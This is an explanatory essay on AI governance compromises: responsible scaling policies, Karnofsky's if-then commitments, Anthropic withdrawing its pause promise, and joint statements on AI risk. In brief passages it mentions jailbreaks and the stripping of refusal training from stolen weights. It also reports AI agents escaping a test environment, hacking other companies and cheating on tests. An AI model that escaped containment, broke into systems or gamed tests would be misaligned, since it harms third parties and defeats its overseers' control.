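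Since most people did not share Karnofsky's views, he expected a campaign for an immediate pause to win only part of what it asked for. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but let companies keep improving their chips and algorithms, so that AI would advance suddenly once the ban ended. If enforcement was weak, careful developers would stop, leaving careless ones to continue. Karnofsky tentatively thought that a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first, but that a pause by executive order, which the next president would probably overturn, would be bad. These opinions show why he cared so much about how many people agreed.

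He then described three groups who would reject an immediate pause and claimed that all of them should support RSPs. He did not explain separately why each group should, but the reasons follow from how an RSP works.

| What the group believes | Objection to a pause now | Reason to accept an RSP |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is distant, far-fetched or ridiculous | It would stop useful work for nothing | The tests will find no danger, so the only cost is testing |
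| The danger may be real and close, but safety research will keep up, partly by studying more capable models | It would deprive researchers of the models they need to study | Work continues, and the protections will be ready in time |
| The danger is real and close but may be small, and it matters more that the United States stays ahead | It would let other countries catch up | Work continues unless a model proves dangerous |

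The argument is weakest for people who worry about foreign competition. A conditional pause would stop an American company just after it had built something powerful, which is when these people would most want it to continue. They have reason to accept an RSP only if they expect the condition to be met rarely, or expect rivals to stop too.

Finally, Karnofsky argued that broader agreement would make it easier to get well-designed and well-enforced regulation. He said little about how, but his examples of partial pauses suggest that a law with wide support is more likely to outlast a change of government and less likely to need loopholes to pass. He also thought that nobody yet knew how to write good rules for AI, so it would help if companies made a first attempt and others learned from its faults. The most valuable thing to establish was that some conditions would justify a pause, and people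 could argue later about adding more conditions.

One early critic questioned whose agreement Karnofsky was seeking, writing that polls suggested the public would support a strongly enforced global pause and that public disgust could restrain the industry even without a law. Another reader doubted that this support would survive the job losses if a pause on hardware dismantled companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Polls from 2026 haven't settled the matter. But the critic's question still matters, because Karnofsky designed the compromise for three groups whose opinions are those of people who already follow AI closely.

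### An example: advice on making weapons

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Karnofsky worked through one commitment in detail. It addressed the danger of an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the skill to make such weapons, and very few of them would want to. He cited congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public, and noted that others might give a lower number. A sufficiently capable model would give anyone who could use it the help of such an expert.

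The "if" in the commitment is a tripwire, an ability that triggers the need for more protection. Karnofsky's example is a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep experience in the field. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

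The "then" has two parts because there are two ways to get the advice. A user might "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into answering requests it was trained to refuse, so the company may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to do this. A thief might instead copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and remove the training to refuse. So the company must also store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. If the company can't do both, it should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as soon as tests showed that the tripwire was near.

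The hard part is finding out how close a model is to this capability. The ideal experiment would give ordinary people basic equipment and the AI model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. No one can run this experiment responsibly. Researchers could run a similar experiment with a harmless pathogen that is about as difficult to work with, but this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI in a chat, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick automatic tests. Most tests in 2024 were even simpler and just had the model answer questions about biology and chemistry.

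Answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. A model that answers the questions badly is very unlikely to manage the harder task, so a low score is good evidence of safety. A high score shows only that the model might be dangerous, but this limitation was acceptable while models were scoring badly.

Tests can also miss abilities that a model would show with better prompts, further training or extra tools. To allow for this, Anthropic set its tests to give an early warning. It aimed for a safety margin of a sixfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It planned to test again after every fourfold increase, so that a model should set off the warning before it became dangerous.

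Karnofsky presented the arrangement as an appealing compromise. People who think the dangerous ability will come soon can expect strong protections soon, while people who think it will come late or never can expect little more than some testing. He admitted that no test would completely rule out a dangerous ability, and that the framework might never be cautious enough for people who consider the risk huge and imminent.

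He also said that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many smaller incidents. Many present harms build up this way. The compromise can therefore bring together people who disagree about catastrophic risk, but it has little to offer a union or a parents' group mainly concerned with something else.

### What the compromise is worth to each side

Some made-up numbers can illustrate when both sides should accept the deal. Suppose testing a model costs 1, a pause costs 100, avoiding the harm from a dangerous model is worth 300, and doing nothing counts as zero. A sceptic puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 1%, and a worried person puts it at 50%.

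A pause now has a benefit of 300 if the model is dangerous and a loss of 100 either way. The sceptic, who sees a 1% chance of danger, values it at 0.01 × 300 − 100 = −97. The worried person, who sees a 50% chance, values it at 0.5 × 300 − 100 = +50. Under the conditional policy, everyone bears a loss of 1 for the test, and the pause happens only if the test finds a danger. Each danger found then gives a net benefit of 300 − 100 = 200. With a perfect test, the sceptic values the policy at 0.01 × 200 − 1 = +1, and the worried person values it at 0.5 × 200 − 1 = +99.

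| Policy (illustrative values) | Sceptic (1% danger) | Worried person (50% danger) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pause now | −97 | +50 |
| Conditional pause, perfect test | +1 | +99 |
| Conditional pause, test that catches half of the dangers | 0 | +49 |

With a perfect test, the conditional policy is the best choice for both people, even though they still disagree about the danger. The worried person prefers it to a pause now because it avoids the half of pauses that would be unnecessary.

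If the test catches only half of the dangers, the sceptic gains nothing by testing and the worried person does slightly better with a pause now, so neither has a reason to agree. On these numbers, the test has to catch more than 50% of dangers for the sceptic to agree and more than 51% for the worried person to agree. Someone who put the chance of danger at 90% would want a test that caught at least 95%.

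False alarms hurt the sceptic most. If the test catches every danger but also flags 5% of safe models, the sceptic's figure drops from +1 to about −4, while the worried person's drops only from +99 to about +97.

A broken promise has the same effect as a danger the test misses. If the test is perfect but the company would keep its promise only half the time, the values are again 0 and +49. The compromise therefore depends as much on the company keeping its promise as on the test.

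The example also assumes that one company's pause prevents all of the harm. If rivals would build the same dangerous model anyway, the pause might prevent only a quarter of the harm, worth 75. Pausing would then be a net loss, even for someone certain that the model was dangerous. Karnofsky's Carnegie paper suggested an escape clause for this problem, which would let a company set its commitments aside if a rival without them was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes it easier for a company to commit, but makes the commitment worth less to the worried side.

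### From company policies to laws

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar framework that December. OpenAI graded risks from low to critical. It said it would release a model only if its risk was rated medium or below after protections were in place, and would stop developing any model still rated critical. Google DeepMind's framework named dangerous abilities but left the company to choose protections case by case. Anthropic's wording was the firmest, because it committed the company to pause training whenever its models' abilities advanced beyond its safety procedures.

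Around the time of a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in 2025. They agreed to define which risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below that level, and not to develop or release a model if no protection could keep the risk low enough. The signatories included Meta, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, so the conditional pause had won formal support well beyond the company that first adopted it.

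Some signatories did not follow through. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted such frameworks. Even if all twelve had signed in Seoul, at least four of the sixteen signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline.

Lawmakers then took up part of the idea. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act all call on developers of the most advanced models to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund describe the company policies as a foundation for these rules. SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European code contains a similar provision. As Karnofsky had hoped, the RSPs gave legislators a working practice to copy.

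The promise to stop, however, did not become law. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2026 that governments had not come close to requiring ambitious protections or a pause under stated conditions. He concluded that, in the current political climate, it is much easier for a law to require what companies already do than what none of them does. This limits how useful a voluntary policy can be as a model for regulation. A company that publishes its tests makes it easier to require published tests, but nobody can cite pausing at a tripwire as normal practice until some company has done it.

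To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its RSP. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took this as proof that a company can write one policy for the law and another that it takes seriously. If so, a company may keep its more ambitious promises outside the law, where it can freely change them.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

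Anthropic sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 covered models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, the company put the ASL-3 protections into effect, including filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the RSP. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to cooperate.

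On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy. It kept the ASL-3 protections but dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had promised to protect more capable models against theft by governments, but now recommends this protection for the industry instead. It also promised to publish a "Risk Report" every three to six months and a "Roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals.

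The old promise was never absolute. As Williams and Freund recount, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Under both, Anthropic started from strict protections and could relax them if others did less, whereas under version 3.0 it starts from weaker protections and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

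Karnofsky had argued for the change since February 2025 and led the work on the new policy. One of his reasons was what he called the "grey zone", where a company can't show that a model is safe but also can't convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after efforts that included a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic described the same problem in its announcement. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, and better studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

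The weapons example already showed this weakness of easy tests. In the worked example, a company with an unclear result has to choose between risking a false alarm, which the sceptic will resent, and risking a missed danger, which the worried person fears. Karnofsky had once imagined a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious harm, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. He came to think this was a mistake.

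Weak political will was another reason. Karnofsky recalled that he and METR had designed RSPs when the prospects for strict regulation looked better than they ever had. By 2026 policymakers in Washington cared more about competitiveness, and he thought a company pausing alone would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns about slowing down without regulation.

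Karnofsky also thought the policy distorted Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or meet requirements that he considered unachievable in time. He described enormous pressure, which he had felt himself, to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections were on track. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The pressure matters for the compromise because, in the original plan, the company that would have to pause also ran and interpreted most of the tests.

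Karnofsky added that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs, which were meant to make companies work harder on protections, try out practices that could become law, and build agreement about the risks. His earlier writing largely supports this. The Carnegie paper warned that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and *We're Not Ready* valued agreement on conditional pauses mainly as a route to regulation. But Anthropic's policy did contain a commitment to pause. Karnofsky conceded that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and he wished the first version of the policy had not given that impression.

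### The critics' replies

Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise just because it had made it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people who break promises to answer for them. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which collects many of the reactions, Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast.

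The comments under Karnofsky's 2023 essay include an example. A reader complained that Anthropic's RSP did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to resume. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and that such criticism was lazy. Another reader checked the passages Hubinger quoted and found only one specific condition for pausing and nothing about how long a pause would last. After version 3.0 of the RSP appeared, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never change.

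Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it would make it harder for companies to cooperate with each other and with governments in the future. Many in the AI-safety community had accepted the RSP as a bargain that let Anthropic keep building more capable models because it would stop if they became too dangerous. Worried people gave up some of their opposition in 2023, and the company gained recruits and goodwill. Anthropic would have to give something up only later, when a model crossed a threshold whose safety requirements it could not meet, and it changed the terms before that happened. Other groups considering whether to offer support now in return for a conditional promise have reason to ask who will enforce it.

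Yudkowsky said he did not feel betrayed because he had never believed in the policy. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replied to critics that the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments still had some force because they let outsiders verify more.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. They preferred an open admission to either outcome. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They also doubted that admitting in a report that a model was dangerous would alarm the public as much as pausing would.

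Some evidence suggests that goals without penalties can work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the company's goal of building an internal system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. The company reported meeting this goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and meeting it did not require giving up a product or delaying a model.

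### Objections from people who wanted to stop

Some opponents had rejected the compromise from the start. In 2023 Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed only as Gabe argued that RSPs misrepresented what safety advocates believed. They wrote that many people in the AI-safety community privately thought all progress toward human-level AI should stop, but supported RSPs much more loudly in public. When Leahy and Gabe asked politicians and investors to back a halt, they heard that most of the community disagreed with them. They also accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of using the RSP to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

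Leahy and Gabe called this lying. Several readers thought the word was wrong. One pointed out that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide that they want $20. Another asked whether most people at the organizations Leahy and Gabe criticized actually wanted to stop, since people may be silent because they don't hold that view.

The charge of concealment doesn't apply to Karnofsky, because *We're Not Ready* states plainly that he would pause immediately if the decision were his. But the more practical part of the complaint still holds, because legislators seldom read long essays, and presenting a policy as the middle ground affects what they regard as extreme. Advocates of a second-best policy can reduce this problem by stating their first choice each time, though that may put off the moderate allies the compromise was meant to attract.

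The other fear was that governments would treat RSPs as sufficient and either not regulate or just write the companies' own policies into law. Karnofsky answered that supporters of RSPs should say openly that regulation was necessary and should be stricter than what companies imposed on themselves. He expected the industry's policies to serve as a minimum if political support for regulation was strong. If it was weak, he thought having conditional pauses in industry standards at all would be a major benefit. He also felt uneasy about opposing an improvement just because people might mistake it for a full solution.

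Events since then partly support each side. RSPs did not prevent regulation in California, New York or Europe, and they made those laws easier to write. But the laws mostly require companies to publish their own policies, which is close to what the critics predicted. At the federal level, voluntary promises have so far taken the place of binding rules. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord created no new legal requirements and that Trump said AI firms should police themselves. Trump opposed new AI rules anyway, so RSPs are unlikely to be why Congress had passed none of the bills it was considering.

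### Which predictions held

Karnofsky was right that companies with very different views of the risk would adopt RSPs, and that regulators would build on them. His more important prediction, that broad agreement would form around conditional pauses, was wrong on the evidence up to early 2026. Companies agreed to the idea while it required little of them. Anthropic has since said that its thresholds did little to create agreement about the risks, and it withdrew its commitment to pause before any threshold had required it to pause.

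The failure came mainly from the problem Karnofsky had put third, the fear of losing a race. People who thought the danger was far-fetched had little reason to fight a policy that mostly required testing, but competition put pressure even on a company whose leaders took the danger seriously. Karnofsky had expected conditional pauses in industry standards to be especially valuable if political support was weak and governments would not act. Instead, the lack of government action became one of Anthropic's main reasons for removing its own conditional pause.

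His prediction that wide agreement would produce better regulation remains untested, because the agreement never became wide enough.

Interest in slowing down grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI models broke into other companies' systems during testing and a researcher resigned in public. These events persuaded people in a way that test scores had not. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This is an if-then commitment with no tripwire, and Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained how the company would find out that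 it could not.

Anthropic then chose to slow down, though no published condition required it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on November 30 the company said it would halt the general release of new advanced models. It also moved early training of its next model from November to January, a six-week delay, and said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Amodei described the delays as costly. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself, but six weeks is probably too short to settle that. Amodei said that no specific safety risk had prompted the training delay.

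## Joint statements and how their wording decides who signs

Signing a joint statement carries much less risk than promising a conditional pause, which may one day require a company to halt its work. A statement can therefore unite people who would never agree on a policy. Its drafters largely decide who signs, because each claim or demand they add makes the statement stronger but also gives somebody a reason not to sign.

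Suppose 1,000 people would sign a statement that only expresses concern about AI. If 80% of them would accept any given extra clause, and objections to different clauses are unrelated, adding one clause leaves 800 signers, two leave 640 and three leave 512. In practice, the same people tend to object to several clauses, so the total falls more slowly. The greater danger is that a single clause loses a whole group. For example, engineers at an AI company may agree with every warning in a statement but refuse to sign it if it demands that the company stop work.

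Adding a demand to a joint statement loses more signatures than adding a reason, because signers have to accept every demand but need only one good reason to do so. A drafter who offers several reasons as alternatives can therefore attract people who have different fears.

### Four statements compared

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organized two of the best-known statements, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a one-sentence warning, announced in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Employees of AI companies signed the fourth statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. Mowshowitz reprinted its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the launch-day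 list of signers and their comments in *Pacing the Frontier*.

| Statement | Demand | Reasons given | Signers | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, or governments make them. Seven kinds of regulation and public spending follow. | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | 27,565 by early May 2023, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | How to measure "more powerful" |
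| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | Only a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war | More than 350 at launch, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | What anyone should do |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | In a separate paragraph: economic, political and security fears, and extinction | 71,390 so far, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | Who imposes the ban, and who judges when to lift it |
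| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government supports an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI | AI may soon automate AI research, and competition stops anyone from slowing alone | 1,134 at launch, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta | What the tools are, and when to use them |

Future of Life Institute staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signers first saw the text when asked to sign it. They could only sign the whole letter or decline. Some signers hedged afterwards, and the institute replied that not all of them agreed with the whole letter. Such partial disagreement was predictable because the letter made so many demands.

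The word "now" probably lost the letter more signatures than any other. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent reviews before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The drafters quoted this and answered, "We agree. That point is now." An executive could agree with OpenAI's statement but decline to sign because they thought that point had not yet come. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that few people from the leading labs had signed, though the list of prominent signers includes three researchers from DeepMind.

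Ten weeks later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word sentence, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he kept it short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a list like that dilutes the message. The center first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then spread to employees of the labs.

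These two statements appeared so close together that comparing them is the nearest available test of how wording affects who signs. The comparison is imperfect because the organizers recruited differently and Hinton left Google in between. Still, the sentence about extinction was more alarming than most of the pause letter, and company leaders signed it. The demand to pause seems to have kept them away in March more than the description of the danger did. A softer demand could not win over people who rejected the danger itself. Meta's leaders did not sign, and Yann LeCun, who ran its AI research, did not sign at launch.

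In 2025 the Future of Life Institute again made a demand, this time a tougher one, because the ban it called for on superintelligence has no end date. The reasons are in a separate paragraph headed "Context", which lists fears ranging from "human economic obsolescence" to extinction, so people could sign for any of them. The two conditions for lifting the ban also helped, because they let people who would welcome superintelligence once it is safe sign alongside people who never want it.

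The result was an unusual list of signatories. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex in the same sentence as Bannon. Turning Point USA, a conservative group, also noted that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, had signed. But the wording made signing awkward for AI companies. As the institute notes in its introduction, many of them have stated that they aim to build superintelligence, so their leaders would have been asking for a ban on their own plans.

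### Asking for the ability to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and that society "may need the option to buy time". The signers asked the US government to help develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and unlike an if-then commitment, the letter names no condition under which anyone would have to.

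This made it much easier for company staff to sign. They did not have to believe that AI was already moving too fast. They also did not have to criticize their employers, because the text blames competition between companies and between countries. The government would have to act first. Mowshowitz thought "pace" was a particularly good word choice and that "stop" would have lost many signers.

Seventy signers left public comments, and these show how much disagreement the wording allowed:

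- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe that the current pace was dangerous, but wanted the option of slowing down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.
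- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, and to avoid slowing down while competitors advanced.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of the signers and says in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that "they don't want a pause". The signers' comments show that this was true of only some of them. David Clyde of OpenAI, for example, was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

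Dean Ball's two decisions suggest that the wording mattered. In 2025 he criticized the superintelligence statement for not explaining how a ban would work. In 2026 he signed the request to work out a plan, and wrote that failing to have one would be negligent. He had joined OpenAI in between, which may explain part of the change. Two of the DeepMind researchers who had signed the more demanding pause letter, Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, also signed the 2026 request.

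The signers were a small share of company staff. Mowshowitz quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, that put them at 9.8% of Anthropic, 3.3% of OpenAI and 1.9% of Google DeepMind. Their seniority partly made up for their small share, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which makes it harder to claim that the wording won the company over. The break-ins had also frightened people, so a blunter letter might have done well that week, but nobody circulated one.

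Nate Soares of MIRI found the text too soft, though he was glad it existed. He objected to the opening phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it assumes that AI is basically good and needs only some extra care. He thought ordinary readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI systems breaking into companies, while many signers meant systems that could replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control, and he thought the word "may" already gave signers enough protection.

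Mowshowitz agreed that people ought to be able to sign Soares's version but did not expect them to. He said the letter was on the "Pareto frontier", meaning the drafters could not have said more without losing signers. Neither he nor Soares could show how many signers would have left.

In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, Soares gave a further reason to worry about softness. Some of his allies thought a failed AI bill might have passed in a more watered-down form. He drew the opposite lesson from the objections of Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who talked about competition with China and rules that protect big companies. He concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary business regulation and had not understood that it was about extinction. A vague statement carries the same risk, because readers may not understand what its signers mean.

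### Shared demands and shared words

The first RSPs were an attempt at what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) explains that people with different basic values make law together by agreeing on a result and a narrow explanation for it, and leaving out their fundamental principles. For example, some people want to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, and others because they want stable ecosystems or hope for new medicines, but all of them can vote for the same law.

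People can also do the reverse and agree on a principle but not on what it requires. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), Sunstein gives the example of legislators who agree that regulation must be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety". Regulators who took no part in the agreement then have to decide what these terms mean. Sunstein places a third form between these two, in which people agree on a mid-level rule, such as a ban on racial discrimination, but disagree about both the theory behind it and the cases it covers.

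The extinction statement is an agreement on a principle, since nobody can tell from it which laws its signers would support. The superintelligence statement calls for a definite result, the ban, but "broad scientific consensus" is as open to interpretation as "feasible". Whoever decides whether that consensus exists will decide much of what the signers left open. "Pacing the Frontier" comes closest to the kind of agreement that most interested Sunstein, because its signers want one limited thing for many reasons. But they have agreed only to prepare and still have the harder decision to make.

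In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using such agreements between researchers who worry about AI's near-term effects and those who worry about the long term. They thought the method suited urgent issues where nobody could soon resolve the underlying dispute. Disinformation is one of their examples. A researcher concerned about elections and one concerned about civilization's ability to handle a later crisis could support the same rules against it. Their other examples include military AI and norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse.

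Stix and Maas cite a handful of historical cases as evidence that unity helps. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for a 1972 arms treaty, while a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers left their field caricatured. Stix and Maas chose these cases to illustrate the point, so the cases don't show how often united groups fail.

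Stix and Maas acknowledged drawbacks to this approach. People who never discuss their differences won't know when their agreement will break down, and if they settle early on one policy, they may miss a better one that further debate would have revealed. The worst outcome is a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which discourages debate without producing any policy. Stix and Maas advised focusing on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

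Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who signed the pause letter, identified a different problem in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*. He asked people what they meant by "consciousness", and their answers varied widely without their realizing it. Each used the word for some inner experience that they valued, so they all agreed that consciousness was valuable. Critch called this a conflationary alliance, one that forms because its members use a word in different senses without noticing. His evidence was a set of informal interviews about one word, but the same thing could happen with a petition.

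One way to tell whether signers agree on a demand or only on its wording is to ask each of them separately what the statement would forbid or require in a particular case. If they give the same answer, even for different reasons, they agree on the demand. If their answers differ and they know it, they have postponed an argument. If each wrongly assumes that the others would give the same answer, they agree only on the wording.

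"AI safety" does badly on this test because each faction means something different by it. A bill to protect teenagers from chatbots, for example, would satisfy only some of those factions. A coalition "for AI safety" therefore has no common demand until someone names a specific measure.

"Human control" works a little better, but people disagree about which humans. An engineer may mean that operators can correct a system or switch it off. The pause letter also objects to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". Among the signers of "Pacing the Frontier", Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic processes to set the pace of AI, and Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put control in a few hands. If a system always obeyed one company's chief executive, the engineer would be satisfied, but the others would object strongly.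 They can all oppose building a system that nobody can switch off, but their alliance comes under strain when someone builds a controllable one and has to decide who controls it.

"Superintelligence" is the most specific of the three, and the Future of Life Institute published a definition with its statement. Bannon and Hinton can both say that no company should be allowed to build it yet, presumably for different reasons. But one signer may picture a much better chatbot and another a system able to outwit governments, and nobody can say in advance which training run would cross the line. Enforcement would also divide the signers, because a worldwide ban needs China's cooperation and Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI.

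Even the word "pace" means different things to different people. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted to slow the race down. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant moving more research into safety, not doing less of it. Both can support building the tools, but their public comments show a difference that will matter when the government asks what the tools should do.

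### What the statements changed

The pause letter did not produce a pause, and Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* noted two months later that the moratorium had yet to happen. The Future of Life Institute credited the letter with adding to momentum elsewhere. UNESCO used it to urge governments to move faster on its AI ethics principles, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission that week to stop new releases of GPT. The center's president had signed the letter, but he may well have wanted to file the complaint anyway.

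The extinction statement had modest aims and largely met them. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organizers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. A view is common knowledge in a group when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. Hendrycks told Roose that many people in AI had expressed such fears only in private, and called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

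News coverage changed at once. CNN and *The New York Times* led with the risk of extinction, and Mowshowitz recorded in *AI 14: A Very Good Sentence* that when a reporter raised it at the White House, "no one laughed" this time. The change in coverage is the clearest effect of any of the four statements, because the reports were about the statement itself. People could now talk about the risk without embarrassment, but the White House had not committed to anything.

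The superintelligence statement came with a poll in which about two-thirds of American adults said nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety reported that the statement drew wide coverage and a dispute over its usefulness. Ball and others complained that it offered no way to carry out a ban. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Congress has not passed such a ban.

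"Pacing the Frontier" gave the debate a phrase that Amodei used in the title of his November essay proposing legislation. It is harder to show that the letter influenced policy. AI chiefs called for a slowdown in September, after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter while at Anthropic. That month the lead sponsors of three state AI laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They opened it with reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, which suggests that these incidents would have prompted them to act even without a letter from staff. President Trump also signed an accord with six companies in September, but the letter's signers had asked for an international effort.

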